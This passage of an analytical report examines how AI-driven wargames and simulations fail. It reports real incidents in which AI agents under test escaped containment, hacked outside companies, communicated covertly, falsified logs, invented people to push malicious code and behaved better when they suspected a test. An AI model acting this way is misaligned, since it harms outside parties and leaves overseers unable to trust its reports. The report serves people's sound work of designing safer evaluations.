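|---|---|---|
| Players write any move | League and Dawson's peaceful versions | Their nuclear version |
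| Players pick from a menu | Limited side tests by Rivera and colleagues | The main games of Rivera and colleagues and of Payne |

They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 400 runs, 100 for each combination of goals and menu, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14-percentage-point effect of either one, assuming nuclear use in about half the games. Detecting whether a menu makes an explicit goal more dangerous is harder, because that difference would have to be about 28 percentage points to be detected as reliably.

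The researchers should also check whether the referee's adjudication causes escalation, which Matlin lists among the ways that games with language models can fail. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of everyone's actions, whichever model was playing. If it tended to describe tense situations as worse than they were, the players may have been responding to that exaggeration. Using the same fixed rules to decide outcomes in all four combinations would prevent this.

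Even a perfect version of the experiment wouldn't refute Panda and Reddie, because an explicit goal may trigger escalation while training determines how a model pursues that goal. To test the effect of training, researchers could take an open model, train one copy further on texts about coercion and another on an equal amount of text about de-escalation, and have both play under all four combinations. People should play under the same conditions. If the explicit goal leads them to turn to nuclear weapons as often as the model does, the game is causing the escalation and the model may be a reasonable stand-in for a person. If people keep negotiating, the model has a bias that matters to anyone using it in place of a person.

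Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers usually reward models for giving the kinds of answer people prefer. Panda and Reddie find it plausible that this encourages escalation. GPT-4-Base seems to count against that idea, since it skipped this stage and chose nuclear strikes far more often than the other models. But the comparison is imperfect, because Rivera and colleagues gave it a shorter record of past moves, and models without this training also follow instructions badly.

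### Why a thousand runs can be precisely wrong

League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because the results can agree closely and still share the same bias.

Suppose human teams would go to war in 40 per cent of games, and a model does so in 60 per cent. After 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the model is about 57 to 63 per cent. It is narrow and excludes the right answer. The typical error of an estimate of the human rate combines bias and chance:

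(typical error)² = bias² + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

Here *p* is the rate of war among whoever plays, and *n* is the number of games. The model's bias is 20 percentage points. More runs shrink only the second term, so the model's typical error never falls below 20 points. Human teams drawn from the right population have no bias. In this example, six human games have a typical error of 20 points, the same as a million runs of the model, and 20 human games have a typical error of 11 points.

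Organisers could subtract a model's bias if they knew it, but they can learn it only by comparing the model with people. That takes more human games than most organisations would like. Estimating how often people go to war to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 games, and the 48 teams in the study by Lamparth and colleagues give a margin of error of about 14 points. People and models also need the same scenario, information, choices and referee, or differences in these will affect the comparison.

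The correction then has to hold in scenarios people haven't played, because otherwise people would still have to play each one. Organisers can check this by calibrating the model on one crisis, predicting how people will play another, and having people play it. One correction may not work everywhere, since the reviewers of George Mason's Arctic game thought its AI Russia too restrained, while Payne's AI players used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. A new version of the model would also need a new calibration.

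Historical crises are an easy source of human decisions for comparison, but a model's training data may include accounts of those decisions. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that reproduces history would match the historical record perfectly but be useless in a new crisis. League and Dawson suggest changing historical scenarios step by step to find when a model stops reproducing what happened.

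Another suggestion is to compare models with mathematically optimal play. This comparison can show whether a model plays well, but not whether it plays like a person. Nuclear war is the hardest case, because even games played by people can't be checked against a real nuclear war.

A model can match people's average behaviour and still vary too little for some purposes. If ten human teams produce seven different plans but ten runs of a model produce one plan with minor changes, a human-AI team that practises against the model will meet too little variety. Cohen doubts that even a model that mirrored people's decisions would capture how odd they are.

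League and Dawson disagree with Panda and Reddie about whether a game without people is still a wargame, but both pairs agree that we learn more from such a game about models than about how people would fight a war. Even as a study of models, a game in which a model acts as president doesn't measure how it would advise one. The same model might recommend patience to an anxious official who asks for help, and researchers would need a game with an official in it to see what the official does next.

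### Simulated users in tests of an assistant

Developers already use language models to simulate the future users of an assistant. The model is given a description of a problem and exchanges messages with the assistant to get help with it, continuing until it has an answer. If simulated users behaved enough like real ones, an intelligence service could test a new assistant on thousands of simulated analysts in a morning.

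A study led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), shows how misleading this can be. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than a control group that used its usual sources.

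When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition about 60 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore correctly showed that some of the assistant's knowledge gets lost in conversation, but greatly underestimated how much. Real participants left out details that the assistant needed, whereas a simulated patient has the whole case in its prompt and can repeat it accurately. Real participants also didn't always adopt the assistant's correct suggestions.

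These participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may describe a problem more fully. The models are also old now, and a newer assistant may ask better questions. Even so, the result shows that a score from testing an assistant alone and then with a simulated user cannot be treated as the score of a human-AI team.

Larger comparisons in customer service have found similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, all with the same assistant. The simulated users gave more information at the start, behaved more alike and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the assistant more favourably.

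The choice of simulator can itself change a test's result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. If an office tested its old assistant with one simulator and its new one with another, it could mistake a difference between the simulators for progress. Compared with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made assistants look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. In an alliance whose officers come from a dozen countries, a simulator could therefore hide problems that affect only some of them.

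Some evidence is positive. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested AI simulators of users, drawing on 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or on writing a document. The simulators performed best when they had a profile of the user, including their background and message style. Their ratings of assistants then had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, this means that simulators and people agree on which of two items is better about three times in four.

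That is good enough to narrow twenty versions of an assistant to five for people to try, but too unreliable for choosing between the last two. The result also comes from tutoring and writing, where the user's aim is clear. The profiles helped in those tasks, but descriptions of the players changed nothing in the Taiwan game, so an organisation can't assume a detailed persona will turn a model into a convincing intelligence officer.

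Simulated users are least suitable for testing whether people catch an assistant's mistakes. If the assistant gives a false range for a missile and the simulated analyst runs on the same model, both may have learned the same wrong figure. The simulated analyst would then accept it, while an officer who has worked with the missile would object at once. But the simulated analyst may also notice a contradiction deep in a long report that a tired officer would miss. The simulation could therefore understate people's vigilance for the first kind of error and overstate it for the second. Because these biases can cancel out, the average detection rate could be accurate even when the rate for each kind of error is wrong.

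## Tests that leak, and players who know they are being tested

A wargame is a safe place to make mistakes only if nothing harmful gets out of it, and its lessons are useful only if people and models behave much as they would at work. In 2026, several large AI companies discovered that their own tests had failed to contain the models being tested. Like wargames, these tests of hacking ability put a model in an invented situation and let it act.

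### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

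OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they found a way onto it. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to the agents' persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they did, and those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones they discussed.

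Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face had nothing to do with their assigned tasks but carried on.

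In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Anyone who judges an AI agent by its log should therefore keep that log where the agent can't change it.

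OpenAI had several chances to stop the test earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after a clean-up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs the company missed or failed to act on.

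### Real companies mistaken for part of the exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that a model published ran on 15 real computers. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

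Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the test, had left the connection open, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may have had no open connection, so this figure doesn't measure how often models misbehave when they have the opportunity. The search also missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

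Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August, in which its Muse Spark model hacked into another company's systems. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which said it was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, add that OpenAI had reported a separate break-in that week. A person familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI's break-in also happened in Irregular's test.

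Google followed on 18 September, confirming that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped when it realised the systems were real and did no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google told reporters it hadn't needed to announce this because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, because the checks took effect only after the model had entered the systems.

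SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that Irregular's error and the escape at OpenAI should not be treated as the same problem. Testers can find an open connection by checking the network before they start, but to stop a model that breaks through a closed one, they need stronger isolation and someone watching while the test runs. The commentary also says customers should be able to find out whether their own test used a faulty set-up, even months later. An organisation that hires a contractor to run a wargame could ask for the same right, since a fault discovered in March may undermine the results of a game played in January.

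In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That judgement is plausible for a model that stopped once it saw that its target was real, as Anthropic's newest model did. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company and continued.

A later case weakens the explanation further. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. When Claude Mythos 5 couldn't reach its simulated target, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. AISI then found that the model often continued even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection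 to the test. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing.

Telling a model that it is in an exercise makes any gap in the test's containment more dangerous if the model treats the exercise as permission. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were and weren't part of the test.

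### What can escape from a text-only game

In a game like Snow Globe, a model only receives and returns text. If the AI playing Crimsonia's premier orders a cyberattack on Azuristan's power stations, the software adds the order to the game's history and the control describes a blackout. The protection comes from the software around the model, so the same model could do real damage if somebody connected that software to a program that carried out its commands.

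This can happen for good reasons. The players in In-Q-Tel's play-test wanted their assistant to work like a search engine, and an organiser might give it web access for that reason.

| Set-up | What the model's output can do directly | What the organisers need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Appear on screens and in later prompts | Who can read the prompts and logs |
| Text and web search | Send search terms to outside companies | What the searches reveal about the scenario |
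| Orders for a simulator | Change the simulated battle | Whether the simulator's computer can reach other systems |
| An agent with tools and a network connection | Run programs, change files and contact other computers | Isolation, live monitoring and who can stop the test |

A text-only game can still leak information. A realistic scenario about evacuating an island may reveal which attack a government fears and how many ships it expects to have. The players' questions reveal what the staff don't know. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, all of this goes to the supplier.

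An office can avoid that problem by running a small model on its own machines, as In-Q-Tel did in its play-test, but it can learn little about one model by testing another. Using approximate weapons data, as the Air Force did in DASH, protects the real figures but makes the task less familiar. Organisers should also keep the scenario and its planted mistakes off the public internet. Otherwise a later model may be trained on them, and the office can't use the same game to test an update.

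False confidence can do harm even if no information leaks. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 factual claims a day in an office's real work, and 20 of them are false. Wary staff check half of all claims and recognise every false one they check, so they miss ten. After a successful game they relax and check only a fifth, so they miss 16, six more a day than before the game, even though the assistant has not changed.

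The office can check for this by counting how often staff open the assistant's sources in the weeks before and after the game. It can also tell staff which kinds of mistakes they had no chance to see in the game.

### Models that recognise a test

A game's results would be misleading if a model's advice depended on evaluation awareness, which is the model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

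The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. Counting how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning gives a lower bound, since they can notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite two such measurements. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80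 per cent during training. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much awareness increased between the models.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' behaviour on safety-related tasks. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test.

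Anthropic argued that this did not stop it from finding important problems with Opus 4.6, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and watched how it behaved in pilot deployments. This defence is reasonable, but it depends partly on evidence from real use, which an organisation that has only run a game doesn't have.

The Mythos 5 case shows that a good result can be hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Anthropic replayed the incident many times from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.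 If they realised, their low rates may not hold in real use.

The size of the distortion depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and on how much more often it suspects one during tests than at work:

failure rate at work − failure rate in the test = (*r* − *t*) × (*s* − *w*)

*r* is the failure rate when the model believes the situation is real, and *t* is the rate when it suspects a test. The model suspects a test in a share *s* of tests and a share *w* of its real work. The formula assumes that nothing else differs between tests and real work.

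Suppose an assistant gives bad advice 10 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 4 per cent when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 80 per cent of tests and, wrongly, in 10 per cent of real cases. Testers will then see a failure rate of 5.2 per cent, while the rate in real use is 9.4 per cent. If the scenario is openly fictional, the assistant suspects a test every time, and testers see a rate of 4 per cent, less than half the rate in real use.

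A fictional game can also make an assistant look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has consequences. If the assistant in the example gave bad advice 10 per cent of the time in suspected tests and 4 per cent otherwise, the fictional game would more than double its apparent failure rate. Without measuring this difference, organisers can't know in which direction a fictional game skews the results.

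### What realistic scenarios can mend

Any capable model will detect that Azuristan is fictional, but organisers can choose a more realistic setting and remove the most obvious clues. They can leave out any statement that this is an exercise, write the documents in the office's usual format, include irrelevant paperwork, and phrase questions as hurried staff would. They can then give the assistant 200 questions, each in a fictional and a realistic version that set the same task. If its error rate barely changes, the fictional setting probably isn't distorting the result much. If the rate changes a lot, organisers have reason not to rely on the fictional game to measure that kind of error.

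A model may still detect that a realistic scenario is a test. One question Li and colleagues used was whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. An assistant with access to the news can find out that the crisis isn't happening, however well the organisers imitate a ministry's memos. Realism also brings back the risk of leaks, because the most convincing scenario contains the office's real plans.

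To check how realistic a scenario looks, organisers could ask the model to distinguish the scenario's transcripts from those of real work. The real transcripts should come from the same model or a close relative, because Li and colleagues found that the model taking part accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations. Every model used as a judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most genuine.

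Researchers at OpenAI have proposed starting from real conversations instead. They delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. An intelligence office could do this with questions its analysts asked last year, so the prompts would be real. But the analyst who asked the question never reads the new answer, so the method tests the assistant without its user.

Realism also conflicts with safety when agents have tools. Giving the model a clear list of the systems in the test may prevent an attack on a real company, but it also reveals to the model that it is being tested. Where a mistake could affect outsiders, organisers should still provide the list, and they can look for evidence of ordinary behaviour elsewhere.

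### People with nothing to lose

Human players nearly always know that they are in a game, and they may behave differently from how they would on duty. No lives depend on the outcome, so a player may accept advice that she would otherwise check. Games also tend to encourage action, as League and Dawson warn. But a player may check advice more than usual if an observer is beside her, or if she is using a tool for the first time and is curious about its mistakes.

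The usual defence is that experts bring their professional habits into the game. The restraint of senior officials in the Cold War games that Pauly studied and the Latvian attaché's correction in George Mason's game suggest that a serious game can bring out professional behaviour. But neither example compares the same person's decisions in a game and in a real crisis.

Habits also depend on surroundings. An analyst who always telephones a colleague before trusting a surprising figure can't do so if the game has no colleague to call. The defence is weakest for what the organisers want to test, which is how people work with an AI assistant, because people who have just started using one have no habits with it. It becomes stronger once players have used the assistant at work for several months.

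Organisers can measure some of these influences by varying them at random across teams. Half the teams could play with an observer in the room and half with only the software recording them. If the observed teams catch many more planted errors, the game's result depends on teams being watched, and the office should expect less checking on an ordinary day. Organisers could also vary the stakes a little, for instance by telling some teams that their commander will read their decisions, but they can't reproduce the fear of a real war.

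When a human-AI team is tested in a game, modest distortions in how the model and the people behave can multiply. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice 4 per cent of the time in a game and 10 per cent at work, while its users miss 30 per cent of the bad advice in the game and 60 per cent at work. The assistant's error rate is two and a half times as high at work and the users' miss rate is twice as high, so the team accepts bad advice five times as often, 6 per cent of the time instead of 1.2 per cent. Planting errors in the advice helps to measure how well people check it, but does not measure any change in how often the assistant makes its own mistakes.

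An office can also compare how well the same people check the assistant's advice in a game and at work. If they agree in advance, the office could occasionally put a false figure into the advice on routine tasks without telling them when. If analysts catch 60 per cent of false figures in the game and 40 per cent at work, the office would need about 95 independent trials in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Somebody has to know where every false figure is and remove any that the analysts miss before the work leaves the office.

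## What happened when tools moved from simulation to real use

The strongest evidence for a testbed is a record of its predictions and what happened afterwards, but automated wargames have almost no such record. The published accounts of the CIA's game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, George Mason's Arctic game and Global 21 all stop at the end of play, so they don't show whether players later used AI at work as they had in the game.

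The US Air Force's DASH trials may eventually show whether performance in simulation predicts performance in real use. Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who leads integration for the team behind the trials, said that tools validated there could move to classified networks for operational use, ExecutiveGov reported in September 2026. The article names no tool that has done so. If several do, the Air Force could check whether the tools that scored best in the trials also perform best in operational use. Even if trial scores had no predictive value, the higher-scoring of two tools would still turn out to be the better one half the time. This would happen in five separate pairs out of five only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result.

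Aviation and medicine also test AI in simulation first, and both have followed some of it into the real world.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

In 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had AI agents fly simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, or close-range aerial combat. The AI won all five match-ups against human opposition, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. Even five wins out of five are compatible with a true winning rate as low as 55 per cent.

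The next step was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while test pilots on board are ready to switch the software off. Developers loaded their agents into the aircraft in December 2022, less than three years after the simulated fights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents flew a real aircraft, but their opponents and weapons were still simulated. DefenseScoop reported that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

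The basic ability to control the aircraft carried over from the simulator, but the software needed extensive changes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. After that many changes, the later flights aren't a test of the system that won in 2020.

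In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second at that speed, so the safety pilots had very little time to react. They did not need to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Hefron would not say which aircraft won, so nobody outside the programme can compare the real result with the five simulated wins.

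Safety rules also changed the task. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by a company that supplied some of the software, mentions strict criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. A simulated crash kills no one and destroys no aircraft, so an agent can learn to win by taking risks that no test pilot would accept. If an agent won some of its simulated fights that way, its record would overstate how well it could fight under the rules for real flights.

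An official involved in the flights told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it was critical to fly agents trained in simulation to check how live flight differed. The team could change an agent using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. This works well because instruments measure how fast an aircraft turns, and engineers can compare the measurement with the simulator's prediction. An office that tests analysts in a wargame has no measurement that precise.

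The flights have since become more demanding. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*). In April the aircraft used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). A parallel programme tested rules that stop the software from breaking limits set by its users. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights.

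Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful. If none failed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent for 27 independent attempts, or 31 per cent if each flight counts as a single trial. The result is good progress for an experiment, but it doesn't show that failures are rare.

These flights also tested how well the AI flies, and the people on board were there mainly to stop it if necessary. The flights show that a skill learned in simulation can carry over to a real aircraft after a lot of correction, but they don't show whether a planner who learns in a game when to distrust an assistant will apply that judgment at work.

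### From written cases to working clinics

Medical researchers have studied people who use AI advice in their normal jobs. They have also measured what happened to the patients, the step that military trials lack.

Language models often outperform doctors on written cases but have yet to bring measurable benefits in live care, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Most of its authors work for OpenAI or for Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The paper studies AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship and see patients on their own. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one if the clinician may want to look at its advice, and a red alert that the clinician has to read before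 continuing.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. They also ignored some advice that was correct and useful. Penda therefore made the second version run automatically. The team first considered having it check a case when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change it. A test on written cases would have missed this problem because clinicians would have had no patient to talk to. A wargame could reveal a similar problem if it included someone playing a minister, whom a player might brief before the assistant's warning arrived.

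Engineers found and fixed another fault in testing, without involving patients. When a clinician acknowledged one red alert, the software started another check of unfinished notes, which could set off a string of inappropriate alerts. A small game should reveal faults like this too.

Korom and colleagues then compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed visit records for errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool at the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The table sets out the evidence, from written cases to patients' health.

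| Evidence | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Quality of the models' own answers | As good as clinicians or better on some tasks |
| 2025 study | Errors that doctors found in the records | With AI, 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment |
| 2025 study | Patients who said they were not feeling better | 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without; could be chance |
| Randomised trial | Experts' ratings of 2,000 visits | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes with AI |
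| Randomised trial | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no clear difference after adjustment |

The clinicians' recorded decisions clearly improved, but neither study could show that patients recovered better. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that it reduced the share of visits with such an error from roughly 55 to 48 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most errors probably did no visible harm within two weeks.

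The trial doesn't show that the tool made patients worse either. Clinics and clinicians contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups; one clinic had 329 in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjusting for such differences, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

A small benefit would be very hard to detect. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all treatment failures, and the tool prevents 13 per cent of those errors. The failure rate would fall from 2 per cent to 1.87 per cent. A trial would need about 176,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, even if every patient's result were independent. The researchers expected to need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital stays.

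This problem is worse for intelligence services, because the outcomes they care about most, such as an unforeseen war, are much rarer than failed treatments. They will have to rely on intermediate measures, such as whether analysts notice a false figure. The Nairobi trial showed that such measures can improve without any detectable change in the final outcome.

In the Penda studies, Penda's staff rated 99 pieces of advice from the first version and found none unsafe. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the second version's red alerts and judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. The two reviews covered different versions and different kinds of advice, but their results are compatible. If 1.1 per cent of advice is unsafe, a sample of 99 will contain no unsafe advice about one time in three.

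The clinicians seem to have failed to act on good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The experts considered 918 of the 1,000 alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, but the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Since just 82 alerts were neutral or worse, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices concerned good advice. Some clinicians may have known things that weren't in the notes, but wargame organisers who plant only false advice could still miss the larger problem. They should also plant correct but unwelcome advice and count how many players act on it.

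The 2025 study also bears on when to hold a wargame and who should score it. The tool's benefit grew after Penda began to train and encourage clinicians to use it, so a test in the first week would have underestimated the tool. The share of AI-assisted visits that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that caused alerts. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent when AI models rated the visits and 13 per cent when doctors did. A language model that scores a wargame may likewise favour teams with an AI assistant.

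The trial is also a useful check on success stories, which can show that AI Consult helps but not how often. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### A tool that went straight to war

US Air Force Special Operations Command did things in the opposite order. Its head, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told a Senate committee on 12 May 2026 about an AI tool his staff had used since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

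The tool passes warnings about Iranian threats to the crews of aircraft and MQ-9 Reaper drones. Much of the intelligence is top secret, so it must be rewritten at the lower "secret" level before it can go to a cockpit or a drone's control station. People used to take 20 to 30 minutes to do this. Conley said AI "bots" now do it in two or three seconds, with people "on the loop". This usually means that people supervise the process and can step in but don't approve each item, and they could hardly read every message in that time.

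Conley described no test of the tool before its first use. He said a small team realised on the first day that aircraft were in danger and put available AI tools to work. He also said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft in the previous 60 days, but Seck's report gives no figures from those data. The evidence for this benefit is therefore the word of Conley, the general whose command built and used the tool.

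His claim about speed is plausible and easy to check from the system's logs. The number of aircraft saved is much harder to establish, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. A crew may have changed course for another reason, or the missile battery may never have fired. Seck names two crewed aircraft that had been shot down over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10, but those losses don't show how many more there would have been without the warnings.

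Skipping the test may still have been the right decision. Suppose 1,000 warnings arrive in a day, and half of them become useless within 20 minutes. If people convert 99 per cent of the warnings correctly but always take longer than 20 minutes, crews get 495 useful warnings. A tool that converts them in time but garbles 2 per cent delivers 980, and it would still deliver more than the people if it garbled nearly half. The case for testing first depends on the organisation being able to wait, and in this example each day of waiting means 485 fewer useful warnings.

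The calculation leaves out two kinds of harm. A garbled warning may send a crew towards a missile, and the tool may leave in a detail that exposes a secret source. The command could check for both by comparing a sample of the tool's messages with the original reports. If the command extends the tool to more units but can't equip them all at once, it could also choose the order at random and compare the units that have the tool with those still waiting.

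A game could have helped before the war, but only if someone had foreseen the need. Conley's team apparently discovered the problem when aircraft were already at risk. A staff that regularly practices crises with new tools in games may notice such a delay earlier, and can then build and test a fix in peacetime.

### What the rules require before use

The US Department of Defense has detailed rules on testing, but they are about weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give enough confidence that a system works in realistic settings against an enemy who adapts. Most new weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use.

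A wargame can't meet these requirements by itself, because it doesn't show whether the actual hardware and software work. But the directive requires that trained operators can easily understand the controls, and that tactics and training are in place before a system goes into use. A game can produce good evidence on both. The directive also requires more testing when a system changes after its first operational tests, and a new senior review if changes to its algorithms or missions take it beyond what officials approved. An office that uses a language model could adopt a similar rule for model updates.

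However, the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so an assistant that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan probably falls outside it, even if a commander relies on that plan to decide where to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring some of this software under the directive.

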